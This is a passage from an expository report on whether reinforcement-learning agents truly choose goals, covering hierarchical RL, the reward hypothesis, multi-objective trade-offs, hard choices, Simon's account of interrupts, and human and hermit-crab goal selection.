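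The Manager learns only from the game's reward. Training compares the total reward that followed each goal with the total that the Manager had predicted. If the reward was higher than predicted, training turns the Manager's goal for that situation towards the direction the agent moved over the next c steps, and if it was lower, away from that direction. *Discovering Temporal Structure* says that in feudal methods generally, the manager defines the worker's goals by maximising the reward from the environment.

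Montezuma's Revenge was a hard test because points are rare and many mistakes are fatal. In the first room, two of the Manager's most consistent goals corresponded to the ladder and the key, roughly the places Kulkarni and colleagues had marked by hand for their earlier agent. The system solved that room in under 200 million training steps and went on to score up to 2,600 points. A single-level agent needed more than 300 million steps to solve the room and stayed at 400 points until about 900 million steps.

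Vezhnevets and colleagues also recorded some of the Manager's goals in the submarine game Seaquest and gave them to the Worker one at a time. One goal made the submarine surface for air. But the hierarchy did not always help. In Seaquest and Breakout, a single-level agent that gave more weight to immediate rewards scored best.

### The best case for calling this goal selection

People who say that these agents select goals can appeal to a definition from psychology that Colas and colleagues use in their survey of autotelic agents. It defines a goal as a mental representation of something in the future that an organism is committed to approaching or avoiding. For machines, Colas and colleagues require a compact code for the goal and a function that measures progress towards it. FeUdal Networks have both. The code is the direction set by the Manager, and the function is the cosine similarity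 between that direction and the change in the agent's latent state.

The goal also works in much the way we expect a goal to. It persists, because the Worker chooses actions based on the sum of the Manager's recent directions, so each direction affects its choices for several steps. It directs behaviour, and Vezhnevets and colleagues designed the connections so that the Worker could not learn to ignore it. The Manager can drop one goal and set another when the situation changes. If a person did all this on the way to a mine, we would say they had the goal of reaching it.

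A sub-manager in Dayan and Hinton's maze has no access to the wider objective, so it learns only to carry out its orders. A worker of this kind could learn to capture the mine even in games that the agent was bound to lose, and would receive full reward for doing so. Describing the mine as only a means to victory fits the manager, but seems wrong for the worker, which has nothing else to pursue.

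This second argument applies less well to the more successful design. The Worker in FeUdal Networks receives both the game's reward and a reward for following the Manager. When Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a version whose Worker received only the Manager's reward, it played worse than the full system, though better than several other altered versions.

Even in the 1993 design, no single part does everything that choosing an end requires. The worker pursues the mine without reference to anything further, but the manager chose it, and only because the choice brought in reward from above. It is fair to judge the agent as a whole, since nobody expects a single region of the human brain to do all the choosing and all the pursuing. But the whole agent works towards the objective at the top. Dayan and Hinton describe rewards and punishments passing down the hierarchy "until the whole system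 satisfies the goal of the highest level manager".

In *CURIOUS*, a paper on a simulated robot arm that chooses its own practice goals, Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019) accept that hierarchical agents choose their own subgoals, but add that "they usually do so to achieve higher-level goals imposed by the engineer", citing FeUdal Networks as an example. They build agents to select goals, so they are unlikely to object to describing machines in this way. But they place a hierarchical agent's choice below an objective that somebody else has fixed, which makes it a case of ranking subgoals. The word "usually" limits their claim to the designs that existed and leaves room for a hierarchy with something other than an engineer's goal at the top.

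One way to check the answer is to imagine that the engineers start rewarding the agent for losing. They would not need to alter the update rule for options at all. After enough retraining, the same procedure would send the soldiers wherever they were most likely to be wiped out, and the agent would want the mine only if holding it helped to lose the game. If the mine had been a final end, the agent would have had some reason to hold on to it through the change. (An agent that had stopped learning might keep marching to mines anyway, and experiments on trained agents look for this sort of thing.)

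### When people supply the subgoals

In some systems, people decide even which subgoal comes next. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained on two small practice games from the strategy game StarCraft II. In one, the player has 450 seconds to produce soldiers called marines. Marines come from barracks, which the player can build only after a supply depot. The depot, barracks and marines all require minerals.

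Xu and colleagues turned these steps into a fixed course of training. The agent first practised building depots, then building barracks, then producing marines with the buildings already in place, and finally the whole task. It moved on when its average reward passed a threshold set by the researchers, or when it had used up the training allotted to that stage. The agent didn't have to work out for itself when to use each skill until the last stage.

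The results were mixed. On the marine task, the best of five agents averaged 6.7 points after 3.4 million samples of experience, while the worst averaged 0.1 and rarely built barracks. An earlier agent without a hierarchy averaged 3 after 600 million samples, but another reached 123 after 10 billion, and a human expert scored 133. On the other task, collecting minerals and gas, the new method averaged 479 points, far below the earlier agents' 3,978 and 5,055. Xu and colleagues think one difficulty was the size of the rewards, which reached several thousand for collecting resources but stayed below a hundred for building refineries.

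Jaeger's complaint that an algorithm's goals come from the people who built it applies here, even to the subgoals. It applies a little less to Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, because that agent chose which of the supplied targets to pursue next.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to find out more for itself. In the introductory example, the agent is a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and receives a reward only for the pickaxe. He knows which items exist but not which ones he needs to get the others. Once he has learned to gather wood and stone, he picks one of them, such as stone, obtains it, and then acts at random to see what else becomes possible. By repeating this, the agent builds a map of which subgoals depend on which others.

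The program then uses the map to decide which subgoals to explore first. It can compare them by their *expected causal effect* on the final goal. For stone, this is the chance that the agent has the pickaxe after a fixed time if it has stone, minus the chance if it does not. If the agent succeeded in 12 per cent of trials with stone and never without it, the effect of stone would be 0.12. An item that made no difference to the chance of getting the pickaxe would have an effect of zero, however easy or interesting it was to collect. Khorasani and colleagues found that their approach needed less training than earlier methods on artificial problems and in the building game Minecraft.

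### When the agent discovers them

The craftsman's program still starts from a list of possible subgoals. Other methods try to find the possible subgoals, as FeUdal Networks did with the ladder and the key. Some older methods look for states that occur often in successful attempts but not in failed ones, or for places that join two well-connected regions, such as doorways.

Klissarov and colleagues sort current methods by whether the agent learns from its own experience, from recorded data, or from large models, including language models, trained on other material. In the last group, it is harder to tell discovered subgoals from supplied ones. When the language model in *SAGA* proposes three settlers and two granaries, no engineer wrote that target, but the model learned from a great deal of text by people who knew what settlers and granaries were for.

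Klissarov and colleagues say that it is still unclear what makes one way of dividing up a task better than another. They also warn that finding the divisions can take more experience than solving the task without them, so the search may be worthwhile only if the agent can reuse them on many tasks.

Vezhnevets and colleagues note that when an agent learns its options directly from the reward for the whole task, the options tend to degenerate. Either a single option takes over the whole task, or the agent changes option at every step. Researchers usually add something to the training to keep several options in use and make each last longer. This weakens one part of the best case for goal selection. Persistence is one of the features that make a subgoal look like a real goal, but in these systems the fixed objective did not produce it, so engineers had to add it separately.

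The objection that engineers wrote the list of subgoals doesn't apply when an agent discovers its own. Engineers didn't give the Manager the ladder as a subgoal, for example. An agent may also discover more than a place to go. *Discovering Temporal Structure* reports that much of the work on learning options consists of discovering reward functions for them. An agent that does this develops its own standard for whether it has performed a skill well. If a goal is a reward function, as in some of the definitions in the first section, the agent has acquired a new goal.

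Even so, an agent that discovers subgoals and ranks them is still not choosing a final end. An agent that has discovered "hold the mine" and given it its own reward function still has to decide when to use that skill. If it decides by comparing values of Q, and Q measures progress towards winning, then it chooses between the mine and the outpost by the same calculation as before, and holding the mine is another means to winning.

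Reusing skills makes this less obvious. A skill for capturing mines might carry over from a game that the agent wins by conquest to one that it wins by trade, so the skill isn't specific to either objective. But in the new game, the new reward determines when capturing a mine is worthwhile, and if mines are useless there, a well-trained agent won't use the skill. The conclusion would be different for an agent that kept capturing mines even when that kept it from winning, because it had come to value them for their own sake.

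The answer could also be different if no engineer set the objective at the top of the hierarchy. Colas, Fournier and colleagues suggest building such a system by putting a second agent like theirs above the first to generate the higher-level goals.

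## What one scale of reward can and cannot represent

The war-game agent could compare the mine with the outpost because it gave each a number on the same scale. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so an agent that always maximises one number satisfies *completeness*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

Completeness allows someone to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. Someone who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies it, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*. Someone who can't rank justice against mercy, and doesn't think them equally good either, violates it.

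An agent with two objectives can still satisfy completeness if it combines them. Suppose an adult is playing chess with a child. She wants to win, and she also wants the child to enjoy the game, which she rates from 0 to 10. If she plays her best (option A), her chance of winning is 0.9 and the child's enjoyment will be 2. If she tries a reckless attack (option B), her chance is 0.4 and the enjoyment will be 8. She could combine them like this:

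Score = k × chance of winning + enjoyment

The weight k is how many points of enjoyment a guaranteed win is worth to her. Combining several objectives into one number by weighting each is called *scalarisation*. If k is 12, A scores 10.8 + 2 and B scores 4.8 + 8, so both come to 12.8 and she is indifferent. If she then finds an opening that raises A's chance of winning to 0.91, A scores 12.92 and she should play A.

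Neither of her goals is a means to the other. But once k is fixed, she only has to work out which option adds more to the score, much like the simulated agent in the four rooms.

### When a goal fits a single reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences over *histories*, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a single reward function can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

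1. *Completeness*: for any X and Y, X is at least as good as Y, or Y is at least as good as X.
2. *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence*: if X is better than Y, then a gamble between X and Z is better than a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
4. *Continuity*: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
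5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee that some number u measures how good each history is. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it changes u, but the agent might need a complete memory of the past to work out that reward. The fifth axiom makes it possible to base the reward on the latest step alone:

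u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here h is a history, t·h is the same history with step t in front, r(t) is the reward for that step, and γ(t) is the factor from the fifth axiom.

A chess player who wants never to use the same opening twice in a row violates the fifth axiom. Whether a king's-pawn opening is good depends on what she played last time, so no fixed reward for that opening can express what she wants. In this case, a designer can easily fix the problem by adding the previous opening to what the agent observes at each step.

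Violating completeness is more serious. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability nor incommensurability. Completeness rules out incomparability, and continuity rules out incommensurability by creating a common unit. For example, someone who ranks a lifetime achievement above a slice of pie may have no unit for comparing them. But if her preferences satisfy continuity, she values some tiny chance of the achievement exactly as much as the pie, which gives her an exchange rate.

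A goal can also fail to fit a single reward even when all the options can be compared. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint can violate independence, which requires that mixing two options in the same proportion with a third leave their ranking unchanged. Take a self-driving taxi that should be as fast as possible while keeping its average safety score at 0 or above. Plan X has a speed of 5 and a safety score of 1. Plan Y has a speed of 10 and a safety score of −1, so it breaks the limit and X is better. Suppose instead that the taxi follows one of these plans half the time and otherwise stays parked, with a speed of 0 and a safety score of 1. Using X gives an average speed of 2.5, while using Y gives an average speed of 5 and a safety score of exactly 0, so Y is now better.

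The theorem applies wherever a goal came from, whether it is the agent's own or one that a designer has for the agent. The woman who clearly preferred music to law may have had preferences that satisfied all five axioms, and she still chose a final end. So even when one reward can represent an agent's goal, the agent may still have chosen that goal.

### Whether one reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. They suggest that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce perception, language, social intelligence and most other abilities associated with intelligence. One of their examples is the program AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for the final result of each game, yet in Go learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence.

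They describe animals similarly, treating foraging, fighting and fleeing as subgoals that serve an overall reward such as reducing hunger. If people work this way too, the chess player who stopped for dinner was ranking subgoals after all.

But it is too easy to find a reward that fits what someone did. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that one can choose a reward to encode any behaviour, and they intend their hypothesis to be stronger than this. A reward of 1 for playing the clarinet and 0 for practising law would fit the career of a woman who became a clarinettist. It would also imply that she clearly preferred music, even if she was torn. To show that she was maximising a reward, we would need evidence that the reward guided her choice. AlphaZero's engineers have much better evidence of this kind, since they wrote the reward and trained the program on it.

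Silver and colleagues said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums can miss good compromises, and that many agents need several rewards and should keep them separate.

Suppose the adult has a third option, C, with a winning chance of 0.6 and an enjoyment of 5. C scores higher than A only if k is below 10, and higher than B only if k is above 15. No weight satisfies both, so an agent that maximises the weighted sum will never choose C. Yet C is a sensible choice for someone who wants a reasonable amount of both winning and enjoyment. The adult could instead toss a coin between A and B, for an average winning chance of 0.65 and an average enjoyment of 5 for the child. Over many games that is better than C. But if they play only once, the child will have either a bad game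 or a very good one, and the adult may prefer to be sure of a decent one.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number can't represent some strict priorities. An adult might refuse to give up any of the child's enjoyment for any chance of winning, and consider winning only when two options are equally enjoyable. This violates continuity, because no positive weight on winning is small enough to preserve that priority in every case.

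These are real limits on reward functions, but they don't support the critics who say that goal selection requires incomparable options. The adult with strict priorities can rank every pair of options. The one who wants a reasonable amount of both could rate winning out of ten as well and judge each option by the lower of its two ratings. A then scores 2, B scores 4 and C scores 5, which is also a complete ranking.

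Another of their arguments is about changing goals. An agent that has only observed its total reward has little information to help it adapt if the total starts to depend on different things, but one that has learned about winning and enjoyment separately can adapt almost at once when enjoyment becomes more important. This would make it easier for an agent to revise its priorities, though it doesn't explain why an agent would decide to do so.

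Vamplew and colleagues accept that a program playing Go may have one clearly defined objective. The two sides therefore have little to disagree about regarding AlphaZero, and their dispute matters mainly for agents with objectives besides the result of a game.

### Hard choices and optimisation

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses Ruth Chang's theory of parity to argue that the reward hypothesis fails whenever someone faces a hard choice, because no pair of numbers can represent options that are on a par.

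In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) thinks it is a mistake to rest this case on a theory about responding to reasons, since no existing AI responds to reasons. Wang's own argument is about how AI agents optimise. Wang calls options "incommensurable" when they are neither equal nor ranked, which this report has so far called "incomparable".

The first difficulty, the *Identification Problem*, is that current agents cannot tell that a choice is hard. Agents with several objectives usually either use scalarisation or find the *Pareto set*. Scalarisation treats any two options as either ranked or equal. Self-driving cars commonly use it, with engineers setting the weights for safety, comfort and progress. The Pareto set contains every option that the agent cannot improve on for one objective without doing worse on another. Researchers used this method to compare hundreds of policies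 for distributing donated livers, and left the choice among the best ones to policymakers.

A, B and C all belong to the Pareto set in the chess example, but options can belong to the set even when the choice between them is easy. If the adult's only options were A and a plan with a winning chance of 0.89 and an enjoyment of 9, both would be in the set, but almost anyone would choose the second. The set also doesn't distinguish equality from incomparability. It is the same for an adult who is sure that k is 12, and is therefore indifferent between A and B, as it is for one who can't settle on a value for k and finds them incomparable.

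Learning from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either. Wang gives the example of someone who goes to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. She may have preferred Lisbon, or found the two incomparable and picked one arbitrarily, or started with no preference and formed one by thinking about it. An AI trained on her choices would get the same data in each case.

Some current agents may not have this problem. Chang says in *Human in the Loop!* that some of the most sophisticated designs allow for incomparability, which she distinguishes from parity. Wang's definition of a hard choice covers both, so those designs may already identify some hard choices. Wang also sets language models aside, on the grounds that they play the role of a decision-maker without weighing objectives of their own, but other researchers have studied language models' preferences.

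### An ensemble of reward functions

Wang suggests a solution to the Identification Problem based on the theory of value in Hájek and Rabinowicz's *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021). They start from all the permissible rankings of a set of options. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If some permissible rankings favour the first option and others favour the second, neither is better. They compare the rankings to jurors, who may disagree even when the jury is inside one person's head. Their theory also allows for degrees, so an option that nearly all the permissible rankings favour is almost better.

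In Wang's version, the jury is an *ensemble* of reward functions, each with its own weights. The ensemble ranks one option above another only if every function does. It ranks them equally if every function gives them the same score, and it classes the choice as hard if the functions rank them differently.

Suppose it is equally permissible for the adult to set k at 10 or at 14.

| Weight on winning | A | A with winning chance 0.91 | B |
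|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| k = 14 | 14.6 | 14.74 | 13.6 |

B scores higher with the first weight and A with the second, so neither is better. Improving A's winning chance raises its score in both rows, but the two weights still rank A and B in opposite orders. The choice therefore passes the small-improvement test, which it failed when k was 12. A larger improvement can settle the choice. If the child's enjoyment of A rose from 2 to 3.5, A would score 12.5 and 16.1, which is higher than B with both weights.

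Wang presents this as a conceptual proposal and has not tested whether it works in practice. Two options can tie at both weights only if they have the same winning chance and the same enjoyment, so an ensemble with these weights cannot represent indifference between options that trade winning against enjoyment. To represent an adult who is exactly indifferent between A and B, the designers would have to use the single weight 12. They would therefore need to know in advance whether her exchange rate is exact or loose, which is a large part of what the ensemble was meant to reveal.

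The designers also have to draw a sharp line, such as allowing a weight of 14 but not 14.1. John Broome directed his argument about vagueness at sharp boundaries of this kind.

The ensemble doesn't choose a goal. People give it both objectives and all the permissible weights, and it reports that different weights favor different options. The agent then needs another way to decide, such as handing the decision to a person or picking at random, but neither would change what it is trying to achieve. Like the agent that scored plans separately for territory and elegance, it would face incomparable options and still not choose a goal.

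The networks in an ensemble can also disagree when there is no hard choice. Suppose the war-game agent has five neural networks that estimate its chance of winning, and three give the mine a better chance while two give the outpost a better chance. They may still disagree after a small improvement to the mine, so the choice appears to pass the small-improvement test. But they disagree about a fact, and the agent could find out which plan is more likely to win by playing out both enough times. The adult could not learn whether k should be 10 or 14 by playing any number of games. Wang draws the same distinction between uncertainty, where one set of weights is correct but unknown, and a hard choice, where no single set is correct.

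### Resolving a hard choice

An agent that could identify hard choices would still face what Wang calls the *Resolution Problem*. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation, without learning new facts about the options. Wang's main example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If he resolved the choice by deliberating, he changed what he cared about most, which he would not have done by tossing a coin.

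The adult might think about why she plays chess with the child and come to care less about winning. She would then reject the weight of 14 and keep 10, which makes B better by her own standard. A program could copy the result by deleting one of its reward functions. If it chose which one at random, it would only be picking. If it followed a rule that engineers had written, a sceptic could say that the rule was now its fixed objective, as with Gershman's proposed agent.

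Wang says that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives as people change their desires. He takes this as a fact on the basis of expert opinion, because it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist. Wang also mentions systems that modify their own reward models to a limited extent, but discounts them because people designed the procedures for these changes for human purposes.

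That narrows the claim considerably, from "no agent revises its objectives" to "no agent revises its objectives as independently as a person does." People didn't design their own capacity for deliberation either, but Wang answers that their revisions don't usually serve a higher being's purposes. This may be a good reason to call people more autonomous, but it concerns who set up the process and why. An agent that permanently dropped an objective would still have dropped it even if engineers had designed the procedure that led it to do so.

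The theorem about the reward hypothesis describes a single set of preferences, so it doesn't rule out an agent that has one complete set today and a different one tomorrow. Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which an overseer, possibly the AI itself, reviews the results of an agent's decisions and updates the weights the agent gives its objectives. Because this is only a proposal, it doesn't refute Wang, but it does suggest that the obstacle is in how people have built agents so far. It also leaves open what standard an AI would use to review its own weights. If engineers supplied that standard, the sceptic's objection would apply again.

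Even an agent that solved the Resolution Problem might not have chosen a final end. Wang notes that an agent resolving a hard choice needs to adjust its objectives only within certain limits. The adult who settles on a weight of 10 still wants to win and wants the child to enjoy the game. She would have to set k to 0 to give up winning as an end.

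## Several goals at once in people and animals

An adult who plays chess with a child has two goals and has to balance them. People are in this position most of the time. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that almost all human activity serves several motives at once, and objected that no existing computer program worked like that. Simon wrote his 1967 paper partly in reply. He agreed that most programs seemed to have a single top-level goal, and he tried to show how a machine could have more than one.

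### Queues, stopping rules and interrupts

Simon starts with a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. It alternates between two smaller programs, one for walking the length of a block and one for crossing an intersection. The block-walking program consists of steps with the left foot and the right. Every step serves the walk to the 1400 block, so a walker with only this program never has to choose between final goals.

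An animal needs food, water and sleep, and none of these is a step towards the others. Simon's first addition is a queue, in which an animal that becomes thirsty while looking for food finishes with food and then turns to water. This works only if meeting all its needs takes a small part of its time, and if each need arises well before it threatens the animal's life. For needs that recur regularly, such as sleep, a fixed timetable is enough.

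A queue also needs stopping rules, or the first goal could hold up the rest forever. Simon lists four: a routine can stop when it reaches its goal, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when it has tried a set of methods without success. In chess, "good enough" might mean any move that wins at least a pawn.

Some needs are too urgent to wait in a queue, so Simon adds an interrupt. Part of the system keeps monitoring while the rest works, and it can suspend the current program. A sudden noise can trigger the interrupt, as can a bodily need that has passed some threshold or an association that causes anxiety. Simon identifies this interrupt with emotion because sudden, intense stimuli both disrupt what an animal is doing and produce the arousal that people call emotional. He acknowledges that "emotion" covers a variety of things, and that his theory probably doesn't explain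 why music moves people.

Simon says that a system can serve many needs without emotion, by using queues and timetables, and needs an interrupt only when something in its environment requires an urgent response. On this theory, a program with several goals and plenty of time could do without emotion.

Some game agents already have something like the interrupt. The agent in *SAGA*, for example, doesn't wait for its next scheduled review when enemies approach a city. But it lacks a second need. It stops training settlers and defends the city because losing the city would lower its final score. A mother who abandons a chess game because her child has fallen downstairs is acting on a need separate from winning the game.

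### Whether piece safety is an end

Simon also thought that critics exaggerated how single-minded programs were. He argued that a goal is seldom one simple thing. A hungry gentleman wants to eat roast beef that somebody has cooked and paid for, with a knife and fork, while wearing a dinner jacket. We could describe his goal as dining in his dinner jacket just as well as satisfying his hunger. Simon thought the same was true of the chess programs he had helped to write, which weighed piece safety against other factors, and he saw no reason why beauty couldn't be one of those factors.

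This is an early version of the claim that game programs have several goals. We can test it by looking at what a program does when a criterion conflicts with winning. Suppose a program counts 9 points for a queen, 1 for a pawn and half a point for each central square it controls, and it finds that giving up its queen forces checkmate in two moves. If its designers want it to win, they will have made checkmate outweigh any number of points, so it gives up the queen. They included the points only because the program usually can't search to the end of the game, and the side with more pieces and more control of the centre tends to win. By contrast, the gentleman would still put on his jacket for dinner if he learned that he could eat just as well in pyjamas.

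Simon could reply that in most positions the program can't search as far as checkmate, so it adds up points instead. Nothing in its calculation connects a safe queen with winning. Only the programmer knows of that connection, much as the worker in Dayan and Hinton's maze had no information about its manager's task. This is a fair description of a single move, but the programmer chose the points as signs of winning and would change them if the program kept losing. Beauty would be a better example for Simon. A program that gave up some of its chance of winning to play a more elegant game would have two criteria, neither of which was a sign of the other.

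In a footnote, Simon says that he is considering only the short run, and that hunger may in some sense be the more fundamental goal. Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) make that sense explicit in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*. A goal has *derivative* importance if the agent recognises it as a means to something else that is important, and *non-derivative* importance if it matters to the agent in itself, as moral and political ideals can. Beaudoin and Sloman hold that people have many motives with non-derivative importance, so no single top-level goal can explain everything a person does.

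A subgoal's importance is derivative, so even a subgoal of a very important goal can be unimportant if there are plenty of other ways to reach that goal. If the agent could earn the same money from three other mines, losing the mine it has would hardly matter, however much depended on winning. The importance of piece safety in a chess program is also derivative, and disappears when sacrificing a piece wins the game.

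Beaudoin and Sloman also doubt that people can rank all their motives. One goal may be good for your health and another for your friendships. They argue that even if you could measure each benefit separately, you would have no common scale for comparing them, so you could often rank your goals only in part. This is close to incomparability, though they arrived at it while considering how to design a mind.

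Beaudoin and Sloman's own design shows how hard it is to give a machine independent motives. They proposed a simulated nursery in which a robot "nursemaid" looks after robot babies that can fall into ditches, run out of battery, fall ill or start hitting each other when it gets crowded. The nursemaid receives more demands than it can handle and has to judge how important and urgent each one is. Beaudoin and Sloman describe these as independent sources of motivation. But they also write that the nursemaid's role is to ensure the well-being of as many babies as possible, and recharging one baby or isolating another looks like a means to that, so the nursemaid may only be ranking subgoals.

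### A one-track mind

In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) tried to explain why most people see a dog, but not a chess computer, as having a mind of its own, even though the computer is far better at chess. They think the difference is autonomy, which requires having the right kinds of goals and being able to select among them, but not creating new ones. For example, someone who chooses between watching television at home and going to the cinema decides autonomously, even if both goals already existed.

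They have two reasons for not making new goals a requirement for autonomy. First, every goal in a deterministic system either comes from outside or arises as a subgoal of an earlier one, so no such system would be autonomous if autonomy required goals independent of its starting design and surroundings. Second, acquiring goals is too easy to be a sign of autonomy. An operating system acquires one whenever a user starts a program, and a random generator could produce goals indefinitely, but neither seems autonomous.

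This view lets more machines count as autonomous than Jaeger's does, since it doesn't matter who supplied the goals. But the agent with the mine and the outpost still doesn't qualify. Covrigaru and Lindsay say that choosing among subgoals is part of any problem-solving process and doesn't make a system autonomous. An autonomous system needs more than one *top-level* goal, meaning goals that it could pursue independently and that aren't subgoals of anything. They write that a chess program has "a one-track mind" because playing chess is the only thing it can do.

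They add that some of these goals should be *homeostatic*, meaning the system has to keep meeting them. A son asked to wash the dishes in the sink finishes when the sink is empty, but a maid told to always keep clean dishes in the cupboard never finishes. Game agents can have homeostatic goals too, such as holding the mine, which the agent has to return to whenever an enemy takes it. But holding the mine is still a subgoal, so the agent meets this condition but not their other one.

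The requirement for several top-level goals can be met trivially. A programmer could put chess and draughts into one program and have it play whichever it had played less that day. This program would have two independent goals and a way of choosing between them, but few people would think it much more like a dog. Covrigaru and Lindsay partly answer this objection by treating autonomy as a matter of degree and listing other things that add to it, such as surviving in a changing environment and attending selectively to what happens there. They also say that autonomy is in the eye of the beholder, so their account may be right about when people will call something autonomous without settling whether it pursues anything for its own sake.

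### How people choose what to practise

Psychologists usually give the people in their experiments a goal. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) instead measured which goals people chose. In an online game, 175 undergraduates played alchemists. In each of 144 rounds, they picked one of six potions, added ingredients in some order and saw whether the flask filled up. Four potions took two ingredients (12 possible sequences), and the other two took four (24 possible sequences). The only reward for making a potion was seeing the full flask.

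On average, they chose each four-ingredient potion in 19 per cent of rounds and each two-ingredient potion in 15 per cent, even though they succeeded with the four-ingredient potions only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the two-ingredient ones.

Molinaro and colleagues thought people might be drawn to goals they were making progress on, including progress that doesn't show. Someone trying to open a combination lock fails every time until the last, but each new combination leaves fewer to try. The researchers call this hidden progress *latent learning progress*. They measured it by the share of possible sequences a player had not yet tried, and set it to zero once the player found the recipe.

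Their best model gives each potion a score:

Score = b₁ × recent success rate + b₂ × share of sequences untried

The chance of picking a potion is then proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For most players both weights were negative, averaging roughly −4 for b₁ and −3 for b₂. Suppose a player with those weights has three potions to choose from:

| Potion | Success rate | Share untried | Score | Chance of picking it |
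|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely tried | 0 | 0.75 | −2.25 | 18% |
| Nearly solved | 0 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 79% |
| Mastered | 1 | 0 | −4.00 | 3% |

In the model based on latent progress, the player mostly works on the recipe that is nearly solved, then moves on once it is solved. Molinaro and colleagues compared five models, and this one best accounted for the players' choices, with 63 per cent of the total weight. A version that also included how the recipes were related had 22 per cent, and one that used visible improvement instead of latent progress had 12 per cent.

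This formula is scalarisation with some randomness added, and it predicts which goal a person will choose next. If choosing by a single score means that a game agent isn't selecting goals, then these players don't seem to be selecting goals either.

A critic could answer that a good fit doesn't show that anyone's brain added anything up, or could argue instead that the potions were subgoals all along, since most players apparently wanted to learn every recipe. But eight players kept making the same few potions. They succeeded 67 per cent of the time, then only 46 per cent when the researchers chose the potions for them. Perhaps they cared more about filling flasks than about learning recipes. If so, the players differed in what they wanted from the game, and the experiment doesn't explain how they came to want it. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that their players chose from a fixed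 menu, whereas people often invent goals.

### Hermit crabs and electric shocks

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and very rarely leave one without another to move into. The review *Changing priorities about protective shelters* describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers housed some crabs in a species of shell they like and others in one they like less. The researchers shocked each crab inside its shell every two seconds, a little more strongly each time. Most crabs eventually got out. Those in the less preferred shells left at 15.0 volts on average, and those in the preferred shells at 17.7.

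The crabs also flinched before they left, and *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that the first flinch came at the same voltage in both kinds of shell. The flinch therefore looks like a reflex, while leaving depends on what the crab would lose. In a second experiment, Elwood and Appel kept the voltage constant, and again fewer crabs left the preferred shell. Crabs that received no shocks stayed in their shells.

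Other animals make similar compromises. The review *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes fish that balance avoiding a shock against getting food or staying near a companion. The effect doesn't always appear. In *Trade-Offs between Avoidance of Noxious Electric Shock and Avoidance of Bright Light*, more shore crabs left a shelter after a shock when the light outside was dim, but so few left that the difference could have been due to chance.

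Escaping a shock and keeping a good shell are separate goals for a hermit crab, and neither is a means to the other. A crab that leaves its shell to escape a shock is choosing between standing goals, so this kind of choice doesn't require the ability to play chess. The crab needn't compare shells and shocks on a common scale, such as one on which a better shell is worth 2.7 volts. It could produce the same result by having a separate pain threshold for each kind of shell, like the thresholds that trigger Simon's interrupt, and leaving when the pain passes it.

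Evidence for a common scale would have to come from testing several needs at once. Suppose a better shell made crabs put up with 3 extra volts, and the smell of a predator outside made them put up with 5. If crabs had one scale, a crab choosing between a better shell in water that smelled of the predator and a worse shell in clean water should choose the worse shell. If they had separate thresholds, there would be no reason to expect this choice.

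### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in 1992 that animals compare different needs on a single scale, pleasure, which he called the *common currency*. An animal that is both cold and hungry has to decide which need to meet first, but it can't compare degrees of temperature directly with grams of food. Cabanac proposed that it compares the pleasure and displeasure each option brings and takes the option with the best total.

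To test the theory that people choose the most pleasant option, researchers can ask them to rate how pleasant each option is and then watch what they choose. This is much harder in animals, where the choice itself may be the only evidence of pleasure. If it is, the theory fits any behaviour, just as a reward of 1 for playing the clarinet fits anyone who plays it.

When people choose between foods, works of art or sums of money, activity in the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain, rises and falls with how much they value the options. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012), in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, mention the suggestion that this activity is a common currency for comparing different kinds of value. They also warn that value tends to go along with motivation and arousal, so a scan may be picking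 up one of those instead. Researchers can test whether people need this area to choose consistently by studying patients with damage to it.

### Preferences after brain damage

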